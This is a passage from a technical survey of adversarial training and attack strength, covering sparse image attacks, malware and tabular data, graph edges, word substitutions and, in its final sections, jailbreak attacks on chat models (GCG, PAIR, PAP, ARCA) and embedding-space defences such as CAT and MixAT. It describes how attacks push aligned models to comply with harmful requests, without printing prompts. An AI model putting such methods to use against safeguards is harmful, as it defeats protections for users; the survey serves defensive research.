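How much the remedy narrows the gap to multi-step training depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-l0 reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, slightly more than the 61.7% that the original 20-step sTRADES reached in 5 hours and 30 minutes. Adding self-adaptive labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES raised its result to 65.5%, leaving a gap of 2.5 points, compared with about 31 between the original one-step and 20-step versions. Repeated runs varied by about 0.7 points. For sAT, the same additions left a gap of about 17 points.

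The gap is larger on other data. On CIFAR-100 at 10 pixels, the better of two versions of Fast-LS-l0 had 52.3% robust accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the best 20-step training. On small images of traffic signs at 12 pixels, the figures were 67.8% and 77.6%. Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the original sTRADES network.

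Fast-LS-l0 also reduced the masking. Its CIFAR-10 network kept 67.2% accuracy under projected sPGD, 67.7% under unprojected sPGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS. On the original sTRADES network, accuracy under the better version of sPGD and accuracy under Sparse-RS had differed by 20 points. Zhong and colleagues did not test the Fast-LS-l0 network with patches, so its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels may also be well below 63.0%.

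### Wrong pixels or uniform sparsity

Croce and Hein suspected that L1 training failed because SLIDE perturbations were all about equally sparse, while Zhong and colleagues attribute the L0 failure to the choice of pixels. The L0 experiments give some reason to doubt that uniform sparsity is the general cause. One-step and 20-step sPGD change the same number of pixels in training, yet at 120 pixels sAT had 0.0% robust accuracy with the one-step attack and 36.2% with the 20-step attack. Mixing projected and unprojected attacks added 20 points to sTRADES, also without changing the number of pixels. The patch results add to the doubt, since the sTRADES network was much weaker against 18 pixels in blocks than against 20 scattered ones.

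These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pixel location either. Taking twenty steps improves both the colour values and the choice of pixels, and the patch attack used much smaller steps in colour value. N-FGSM changes both the number of altered pixels and their positions, so its benefit fits both explanations.

The L1 evidence makes it even harder to separate the effects of uniform sparsity and poor locations. Raising the share of coordinates that SLIDE changes at each step to 5% prevented the collapse, but it also made each step more likely to include the coordinates that mattered. Uniform sparsity is a weak explanation for the failure of Maini and colleagues' L1 training, because their attack varied the number of coordinates. Poor locations could explain it, because the attack always chose coordinates from the top of the gradient ranking.

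A cleaner L1 experiment would still update 1% of the coordinates per step, as SLIDE does, but choose them at random from the 5% with the largest gradient entries. This would vary the locations without changing the sparsity. If training still collapsed, sparsity would be the more likely cause.

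## Binary features, tabular data and graph edges

An attacker who can change a few pixels chooses which pixels to change and what values to give them. With binary data, the attacker only chooses which entries to flip. For example, a malware detector may represent a program as a list of ones and zeros that records which system functions the program calls, and a citation network can be represented as a table with a one for every pair of papers connected by a citation. PGD relies on small steps, but the smallest possible change to these inputs flips an entry from 0 to 1 or back.

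### Relaxing and rounding

The usual remedy is a relaxation. Let $z_i$ be the amount by which entry $i$ flips, with 0 for no change and 1 for a full flip. If the attacker may flip at most $k$ entries, the relaxed set allows every fraction in between:

$$\{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \textstyle\sum_i z_i \le k \,\}$$

This set is convex, and PGD can run on it. It is an L1 ball cut by a box, as in L1 attacks on images, and the exact projection is the same. At the end, the attack has to round the fractions back to zeros and ones. It can flip the $k$ entries with the largest fractions, flip every entry whose fraction is above a threshold, or flip each entry at random with probability equal to its fraction.

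Two things can go wrong. The point where PGD stops may have a high loss that no allowed input shares, and rounding may then flip the wrong entry. A problem with two entries shows both errors. Let the attacker flip one of them, and let the loss be

$$L(z, w) = 4.1z - 4z^2 + 0.5w^2$$

The attacker has three options. Changing nothing gives a loss of 0, flipping $z$ gives 0.1, and flipping $w$ gives 0.5.

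PGD starts at zero, where the gradient is (4.1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, $z$ rises to 0.41, 0.49 and 0.51, then converges to 0.5125, where the slope is zero. The loss there is 1.05, more than twice the maximum over allowed inputs. Rounding gives $z = 1$, with a loss of 0.1, a fifth of that maximum. The other entry, $w$, never moves from zero because its gradient is $w$.

An attack that skips the relaxation and flips the entry with the largest gradient avoids fractional inputs, but it still flips $z$, because the gradient predicts that flipping $z$ adds 4.1 to the loss and that flipping $w$ adds nothing. An attack that tries each flip and measures the loss finds $w$ immediately, but it needs one forward pass per entry for every flip it makes.

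A different starting point also helps. If $w$ starts at 0.1, its gradient is positive, and $w$ grows until the perturbation reaches the budget. PGD then converges to $z \approx 0.44$ and $w \approx 0.56$, the best point of the relaxed set, with a loss of 1.19. Flipping the larger entry, $w$, gives the right answer, though by a narrow margin.

The two errors affect adversarial training differently. The relaxed set contains every allowed input, so its true maximum loss is at least as high as that of the allowed set. A network that resists every input in the relaxed set therefore resists every allowed attack, although it may lose accuracy by also resisting inputs that nobody can submit. Rounding yields an allowed input, but the attack may be weak, as SLIDE's attacks were in L1 training.

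### Malware detectors trained on four attacks

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, compared relax-and-round attacks with attacks that flip bits directly. They represented Windows programs by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function that appeared in their collection. An attacker may add calls to a malicious program but not remove any, because removing one could break it. The number of additions is unlimited, so the threat set of a program that makes 100 different calls has $2^{22{,}661}$ members.

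They trained a small network on 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs, less the 40% they held out for validation and testing. Only the malicious programs were attacked during training, with 50 steps each. Four attacks supplied the altered programs:

- dFGSM moves every feature by 0.02 per step in the direction of its gradient's sign, so a feature can just travel from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. It then rounds with a fixed threshold.
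- rFGSM takes the same steps but draws a random threshold for every feature, so a feature that ends at 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1.
- BGA flips every bit whose gradient entry points towards a flip and is at least as large as the root mean square of all the entries.
- BCA flips the single bit with the largest such entry.

BGA and BCA keep the most damaging version they visit. All four attacks restore any call that the original program contained, and return the original if they find no more damaging version.

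The next table shows evasion rates, the percentage of malicious test programs that a detector passed as harmless. The last column is for an older attack by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's output for "harmless" instead of its loss. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also trained one detector on that attack.

| Trained on | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
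| Unaltered programs | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Training on BCA gave the clearest case of false robustness. BCA raised the evasion rate of the detector trained on it only from 7.6% to 7.9%, but dFGSM evaded that detector 99.5% of the time. The detector was about as weak as the undefended one. One attack also evaded the dFGSM-trained detector 99.2% of the time, though that detector did much better against the others.

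BCA changes at most 50 of the 22,761 bits, so its perturbations are very sparse, like SLIDE's. As defined, it can also get stuck. The bit with the largest gradient entry may be a call that the original program already makes. BCA would then remove the call and restore it, leaving the program unchanged, so the next step would choose the same bit again. The textbook L1 step stalls in the same way when its chosen coordinate is already at full brightness. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but it would explain why BCA did so much worse on the undefended network than the Grosse attack, which they describe as similar.

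Al-Dujaili and colleagues counted the distinct malicious inputs used to train each network and divided by the count for training on unaltered programs. The ratio was 4.0 for rFGSM, 3.5 for BGA, 2.6 for dFGSM, 1.6 for the Grosse attack and 1.0 for BCA, so BCA added almost no variety. They proposed the count, which can be taken during training, as an early sign of robustness. It is only a rough guide, because the Grosse detector had a lower worst-case evasion rate than the dFGSM detector despite its lower count, and even at a ratio of 4.0 the inputs cover a tiny fraction of the threat set.

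dFGSM and rFGSM take identical gradient steps and differ only in how they round. Against the dFGSM detector, evasion rose from 6.4% with the fixed threshold to 21.1% with random ones. Against the rFGSM detector, it was 7.0% with the fixed threshold and 5.9% with random ones. The dFGSM detector had partly overfitted to the fixed threshold, and random rounding largely prevented this.

The rFGSM detector was the best of the six, but its evasion rate under the Grosse attack was 35.0%, six times its rate under the rFGSM attack. It also raised false alarms on 11.8% of harmless programs, compared with 8.2% for the undefended network. All the attacks in the test use gradients, so a search that only queries the detector might evade it more often.

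### Tables with validity rules

Most tables mix yes-or-no entries with categories, whole numbers and measurements, and their columns depend on one another. For example, a total has to equal the sum of its parts. An altered row that breaks such a rule is not a possible input, even if it fools the model.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, treat the rules as part of the threat set. An altered row must lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original and satisfy every rule about which columns are fixed, what range and type each one has, and how they relate. An older gradient attack, CPGD, turns each rule $\omega$ into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the violation. It then follows the gradient of

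$$\ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss of the classifier $h$. The penalties pull the search towards valid rows but do not guarantee that it ends on one.

Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes for CPGD's poor results. Its step size followed a fixed schedule, it ignored whether the loss was rising, it did not check the rules between steps, and it always started from the original row. Their replacement, CAPGD, uses the momentum and step-size halving of Auto-PGD. It also runs once from the original row and once from a random point, and repairs the row after every step. The repair recomputes any column that a rule defines as a formula of others.

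The gradient attack CAPGD was compared with MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered rows and needs no gradients. An earlier version of the CAPGD paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), explains that gradient attacks express validity rules as loss functions, while search attacks express them as fitness functions, the scores a genetic algorithm uses to select candidates. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails.

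The tests covered five neural network designs on four datasets, which record web addresses (URL), loans (LCLD), intensive-care patients (WIDS) and network traffic (CTU). Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the rows of the critical class, such as phishing addresses and botnet traffic. They counted an attack as failed if it produced an invalid row. The table shows accuracy on the critical-class rows, in percent, for six of the 20 combinations of design and dataset.

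| Dataset | Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

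An evaluator who used only CPGD would have judged nearly all of these networks robust. Across the 20 combinations, CPGD found adversarial versions of 132 rows. CAPGD found them for the same 132 rows and 6,597 others. Both attacks follow gradients within the same threat set, so the difference comes from how they search, as it did between SLIDE and L1-APGD.

On the traffic data, however, even CAPGD found no adversarial examples for any of the five networks, and more gradient steps did not help. MOEVA reduced one network's accuracy to 0.0% and another's to 40.8%. With ten times the original number of search steps, it also reduced that second network and a third to zero. The traffic dataset has 360 rules linking its columns, compared with 14 for the web addresses and 30 for the patients, so the gradient search plausibly kept ending on invalid rows. The accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this,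 because invalid rows and rows that fail to fool the model both count as failed attacks.

Elsewhere, the gradient attack CAPGD did no worse than the search attack MOEVA. CAPGD left a lower accuracy in ten of the 20 combinations, including all five on the patient data, and a higher one in eight. CAPGD also broke 477 rows that MOEVA missed, while MOEVA broke 953 that CAPGD missed.

Simonetto and colleagues then trained all 20 combinations on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA. Accuracy under CAA rose in 15 of them. The VIME network for traffic went from 40.8% to 94.0%, and the RLN network for loans from 0.0% to 63.0%. These networks became harder to break with an attack they had not trained on, so the gains are not evidence of false robustness. They don't rule it out either, because the comparison does not include accuracy under PGD, the training attack. CAA also ran with its default budget,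 and on the traffic data a longer search had broken networks that the default search had not.

After PGD training, some networks failed even without an attack. TabNet correctly classified 0.0% of the attacked class of loans and 0.2% of the botnet traffic. On phishing web addresses, PGD training raised TabNet's accuracy from 93.4% to 99.5% without an attack and from 11.0% to 91.8% under CAA, but a network that labels almost every address as phishing would produce similar figures. Accuracy on legitimate addresses would show whether TabNet does this.

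### Flipping the edges of a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from their own features and those of their neighbours. The attacker adds or deletes edges, usually up to a fixed share of the graph's edge count. Xu and colleagues applied PGD to this setting in 2019. Their attack gives every possible edge a probability of being flipped (added if absent, deleted if present). It updates these probabilities using the gradient and projects them so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. It then samples graphs at random from the probabilities.

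Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, draw 100 graphs and keep the most damaging one that obeys the budget. They list the gap between the relaxed problem and the real one among the attack's biggest drawbacks, along with poor scaling to large graphs. When they attacked the training data, starting from zero flips could cause convergence problems, so they sometimes started from a perturbation that had worked on another model. The entry $w$ in the two-entry problem has the same difficulty at zero.

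PGD was the strongest method tested for attacks on the whole test set of a trained model. For attacks on one node, it rarely beat a greedy search that tries every possible edge flip at the node or its neighbours, keeps the best and repeats. This search needs many passes through the model for each flip it keeps, which is practical for one node but hardly for thousands.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Researchers had usually tested such defences on graphs optimized against an undefended GNN. The adapted attacks lowered robustness, summarized over all budgets, by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences then did worse than the undefended network. One of them, SVD-GCN, filters the graph through a low-rank approximation that keeps only its dominant patterns. This approximation has unstable gradients and removes most individual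 edge flips. For the gradient calculation only, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with a fixed weight for each edge that estimates how much of a flip survives the filter. On one citation network, changing 2% of the edges then reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The original evaluations overestimated robustness because their attacks ignored the defence, which is a different fault from training on a weak attack.

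Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of the seven defenses they tested, partly because they considered it an unsolved problem for graph edges, where the reported gains came from additional techniques.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced those gains to the test setup. In the standard benchmarks, the model sees the whole unaltered graph during training, including the test nodes but not their labels. A defence can therefore store the clean graph and use it in place of the attacked one. Gosch and colleagues proved that this solves the min-max problem of adversarial training on such benchmarks, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks.

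A similar shortcut can arise in real training through self-training. Researchers train a network on the labelled nodes, use it to guess labels for the rest, and train a new network on both sets of labels. The guesses come from the clean graph and include the test nodes. On the citation network Cora, Gosch and colleagues found that self-training produced most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training, and that adversarial training without self-training could reduce robustness.

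The shortcut worked almost perfectly for GPRGNN, a more flexible network that learns how much weight to give to near and distant neighbours. After self-training combined with adversarial training against an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contained, its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% without an attack and 80.6% to 81.7% under four attacks with the same budget. A stronger attack would probably not have exposed the problem, because the test rewarded memorization and the network could ignore the edges and recall the guessed labels from each node's features.

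Gosch and colleagues then removed the test nodes from training and added them only for evaluation. Their attack, PR-BCD, is a version of PGD that updates a random block of possible edges at a time to fit into memory. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attack may change 25% of the edges. GCN is the standard graph network, and the last column shows results for self-training combined with adversarial training on PR-BCD.

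| Graph | Network | Ordinary training | Self-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 38.0 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | 45.9 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| Cora | GCN | 44.1 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 52.0 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |

Adversarial training added almost nothing to self-training for the GCN, but it added 5 to 14 points for GPRGNN. These figures are averages over three random splits of the data, and some of the results vary by several points between splits.

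These networks were trained and tested against the same attack, PR-BCD, so the gains could still reflect overfitting to it. A certificate, which proves robustness without relying on any attack, suggests that the gains are at least partly real. It applies to a majority vote of the network over many randomly altered copies of the graph. For 70.7% of nodes in Citeseer, the vote of the adversarially trained GPRGNN was correct and provably could not be changed by adding up to three edges, compared with 44.1% with ordinary training. Three edges is far less than a quarter of the graph, so the certificate does not confirm the accuracies in the table.

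Part of the robustness also comes from the model using the graph less. A budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, and most nodes have fewer than three neighbours, so the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods. On a small test graph, GPRGNN trained against such an attacker learned to ignore the edges almost completely. Gosch and colleagues therefore built a second attack, LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its number of neighbours. The exact projection onto this smaller set of allowed changes is hard to compute, so LR-BCD accepts the proposed flips in order of size until a budget runs out.

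At the same overall budget, PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can, so a perfect PR-BCD would always do at least as much damage. In practice, PR-BCD did less damage to GAT, a network that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour. With ordinary training and a budget of 25% of the edges, GAT kept 35.7% accuracy on Citeseer under PR-BCD and 29.4% under LR-BCD. On Cora the figures were 43.5% and 36.2%, and on Cora-ML 33.1% and 27.1%. Gosch and colleagues note that accepting the largest flips first, as LR-BCD does, gives sparse solutions. These probably lose less in rounding, which would explain how LR-BCD did more damage while searching a smaller set.

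The same gap appeared when GAT was adversarially trained on PR-BCD. Its accuracy on Citeseer was 59.8% under PR-BCD and 55.6% under LR-BCD, and on Cora it was 58.6% and 53.8%. Evaluating with the training attack therefore overstated robustness by at least 4 to 5 points, although the network was still far more robust than the ordinarily trained one.

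## Word and token substitutions

An attacker who wants to fool a text classifier has to replace whole words, because a word cannot change by a small amount. The new text should still mean about the same to a person, so researchers usually give each word a list of permitted replacements.

### One list for every word

Let a text $x$ consist of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and let $A(x_i)$ be the list for word $x_i$, including the word itself. The threat set is

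$$\{\, x' : x'_i \in A(x_i) \text{ for every position } i \,\}$$

The attacker may change every word at once, so the number of texts in the set is the product of the number of choices for each word. A sentence of 20 words with 5 choices each has $5^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{14}$.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the versions of a film review that word substitutions could produce in the IMDB dataset, which is used for classifying reviews as positive or negative. A word could be replaced by any of up to eight similar words, but only if the replacement did not make the text much less probable under a language model. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions, and the maximum was $10^{271}$.

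Merging similar words into one would eliminate the problem, but a chain of similar words can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged every chain of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A network turns each word $w$ into a vector $\phi(w)$, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient $g_i$ with respect to the vector at position $i$. If the loss were linear, the best attack would pick

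$$x'_i = \arg\max_{w \in A(x_i)} \; (\phi(w) - \phi(x_i))^\top g_i$$

at every position. The words share no budget, so this step is as easy as the L∞ step, which also treats each coordinate separately. But a substitution jumps the whole distance between two word vectors, and the attack cannot stop halfway to measure the gradient again. When many words change together, the gradient at the original text may say little about the new one.

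### Searching texts or searching vectors

Adversarial training can search for harmful texts directly by trying substitutions and measuring the loss. Jia and colleagues decided against this because searching at every training step would be too slow. Their test attack, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 60 altered reviews for 40 rounds, took over three hours on 1,000 reviews.

The alternative is to let the attack move the word vectors continuously, as PGD moves pixels. Most points in such a continuous set match no text, and how many useless points it contains depends on its shape. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its only synonym has the vector (1, 1):

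- The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both, is the line segment between them.
- The smallest box with sides along the axes is the unit square. It also contains (1, 0), which lies far from both words.
- A ball centred on the original word needs a radius of 1.41 to reach the synonym, so it also contains (−1, −1), which lies in the opposite direction.

The difference grows with the length of the vectors. Jia and colleagues started from vectors with 300 entries. The box around two of these words has $2^{300}$ corners, and only two of them are words.

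As with binary data, a network that resists every point in the relaxed set, here a hull or a box, also resists every permitted text. But a gradient search cannot show that the network resists every point in the set.

### A search attack against a proven bound

Jia and colleagues obtained such a guarantee with interval bound propagation. The method starts from the box around the word vectors and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. At the last layer, this gives an upper bound on the loss for every text in the set. If this bound is low enough to rule out a change of label, the network is provably correct on all versions of that review.

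The bound can be loose. In the two-word example, a unit that subtracts the second entry from the first gives 0 for both words, but the interval calculation uses only the range of each entry, 0 to 1, so it returns the range from −1 to 1. The method therefore applies a learned transformation to the word vectors before computing the box. A rotation by 45 degrees would put both words on one axis, at (0, 0) and (1.41, 0), and the box would shrink to the segment between them. Without a learned transformation in the right place, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

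Certified training minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss $f$ and the upper bound $u$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} (1 - \kappa)\, f(x, y, \theta) + \kappa\, u(x, y, \theta)$$

During training, the weight κ rises from zero and the box grows from a single point to its full size. Jia and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four random versions of each text to the training data. They tested on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows accuracy in percent for a convolutional network on IMDB and, on SNLI, for a simpler network that adds up the word vectors.

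| Training | IMDB, search attack | IMDB, proven | SNLI, search attack | SNLI, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the proven figure and the search result. For the certified IMDB network, these differ by less than one point, so more searching could lower the search result by less than that. For the augmented network on SNLI, the range is 7.7% to 68.5%. Either the genetic attack missed many texts that the network misclassifies, or the bound was too loose for a network that was not trained with it. The two figures are not enough to determine which.

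The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, where the certified network was right 81% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary one. The method also works best on shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, a deep pre-trained language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. That paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

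### Searching inside the hull of synonyms

Two years after Jia and colleagues, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, trained on changes inside the convex hull. They avoided PGD because a projection onto the hull needs an explicit description of it, and the hull changes whenever training updates the word vectors. They wrote each altered vector as a weighted average of the vectors on the word's list:

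$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, \phi(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\hat{w}_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\hat{w}_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th word on the list for position $i$. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so any choice of the numbers $\hat{w}_{ij}$ gives a point inside the hull. The attack can therefore adjust these numbers with ten steps of Adam without projecting.

Because an average of several synonyms is not a word, Dong and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all the words share it equally, so the penalty pushes the attack towards real substitutions but does not guarantee one.

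The tests used the genetic attack and PWWS, which ranks words by their effect on the prediction and replaces them greedily. The accuracies below, in percent, are on 1,000 IMDB reviews for an LSTM, which reads the text in order, and a convolutional network (CNN).

| Training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball around each word vector | 20.1 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
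| Substitutions chosen by the gradient | 72.5 | 66.7 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Box, interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | 64.7 | 59.6 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Hull with entropy penalty | 79.0 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

Training on a ball gave by far the least robustness of the four defences. Training on real substitutions chosen by the gradient did much better, but the CNN trained this way was 23 points less accurate under the genetic attack than under PWWS. An evaluator using only PWWS would have ranked it close to the best CNN.

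The CNN with interval bounds has 69.5% accuracy under PWWS, less than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved. The two results do not conflict, because Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without the language-model check, so the attack could use texts that the guarantee did not cover.

On IMDB, adding the penalty at its usual weight raised the CNN's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS. The hull contains every permitted text with or without the penalty, so a network that had learned to resist the whole hull would also have resisted PWWS. One plausible reason it did not is that the ten-step search kept stopping at blends of words, and the network learned to handle the blends better than the words at the corners. The network may also have used capacity on points that no attacker can submit. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.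 On SNLI the penalty added only one to three points.

Dong and colleagues also used hull training on BERT. Its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The accuracies under attack are all upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because the hull-trained networks have no certificate.

### A test where a solution must exist

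Chatbots run on large language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for extra or reworded text that makes a model comply anyway. An attacker can often use any token in the vocabulary, not just a short list of synonyms.

In 2023, attacks that optimize such text usually failed. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. With 30 tokens to choose, the attacks succeeded in at most 8% of cases. Either the model was robust or the attacks were weak, so the researchers built a test to determine which.

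One study ran GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, on short texts with a huge number of different token sequences placed in front of each, and recorded which token the model produced next. Tokens that appeared for only about one in a million sequences became the targets. This brute-force search had already found a sequence that produces each target, so an attack that finds none has missed a solution that exists. The targets were harmless because the test only measures an attack's ability to search.

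ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. These results suggest that a failed attack is almost no evidence that a model is robust. The tests play the same role as the exact solver for MNIST networks, but brute force can handle only a few tokens or rare targets found by sampling. It therefore measures the attacks on easy cases and cannot certify a large model.

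The same paper then attacked models that also accept images, some of them built on Vicuna. Ordinary PGD on the pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, made the models produce the target text in every attempt. The pixels gave the attack a continuous input with useful gradients. The underlying language model was no more robust than before, so the low success rates on text probably reflected the difficulty of searching over tokens.

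### Training language models on embedding changes

Searching over tokens is expensive as well as unreliable. R2D2, the first adversarial training method that clearly improved the robustness of large language models, trains on suffixes found by GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,570 forward and backward passes for each R2D2 training example. They replaced the suffix with a small change to the embedding of every token in the request:

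$$\{\, \delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i \,\}$$

The radius was 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Ten gradient steps (20 passes) were enough, and whole training runs needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

CAT trains the model to refuse and to avoid the harmful answer on altered embeddings, while a separate set of ordinary conversations keeps it useful. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

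The attack steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, which suits an L∞ set, but the threat set is an L2 ball around each token. The mismatch is probably mild, because if the gradient entries were normally distributed, a sign step would raise the linearized loss by about 80% as much as an L2 step of the same length.

A larger difference from the hull and the box is that this set does not contain the texts an attacker would use. A ball with a radius of a tenth of an embedding's length is unlikely to reach another token, and moving within it cannot add a suffix. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), which uses embedding changes for another purpose, mapped the changed vectors back to the nearest tokens. The changes altered the model's internal representations substantially, but the tokens stayed the same. Robustness in the ball therefore does not logically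 imply robustness to other texts, and experiments are needed to test whether it carries over.

In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, training against embedding attacks often made models more robust to text attacks. On five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, CAT raised average robustness to three text attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. A Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks on the 40 test requests. Fine-tuning the Gemma model with the same loss but no embedding attack gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the embedding attack.

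Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, can be used in place of GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation over only four models, all versions of Gemma. The claim also concerns GCG, which swaps tokens, whereas PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still had a high success rate on the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

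Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a proof that helps explain why the robustness might carry over. They study a simplified transformer that learns a linear relationship from examples in its input. An embedding matrix $W$ first maps each example to a vector. An attacker who shifts an example by $\delta$ shifts its embedding by $W\delta$, which has length at most $\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\|\delta\|$. Here $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. A larger ball in the embedding space thus covers larger changes to the input, and their upper bound on the model's error under attack falls as the ball's radius grows.

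The inputs in this simplified model are continuous, so the proof leaves out the jumps between tokens that make text difficult. Because the bound depends on how unevenly $W$ stretches vectors, Fu and Wang added a penalty on that unevenness to CAT. They reported a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models under six attacks.

### Mixing rewritten texts and embedding changes

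*MixAT* (2025) measured what embedding-only training misses. The researchers retrained CAT with its public code and compared it with training on rewritten requests alone. These came from PAP, a method that rephrases a request in one of 40 persuasive styles. Their own method, also called MixAT, adds embedding changes on top of the rewritten texts. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions of $x$, it trains on

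$$\{\, x' + \delta : x' \in R(x), \; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

so each rewritten text becomes the centre of its own ball. In half of the training batches, the ball stays around the original request. A simpler variant, DualAT, switches between rewritten texts and embedding changes without ever combining them.

The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. The first four columns of figures are for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. "Any" counts a request if at least one attack succeeded, including the four not shown in the table.

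| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any, Zephyr | Any, Llama 3 8B | Any, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | – | – |
| CAT (embedding changes) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| PAP texts only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 37.5 | – |
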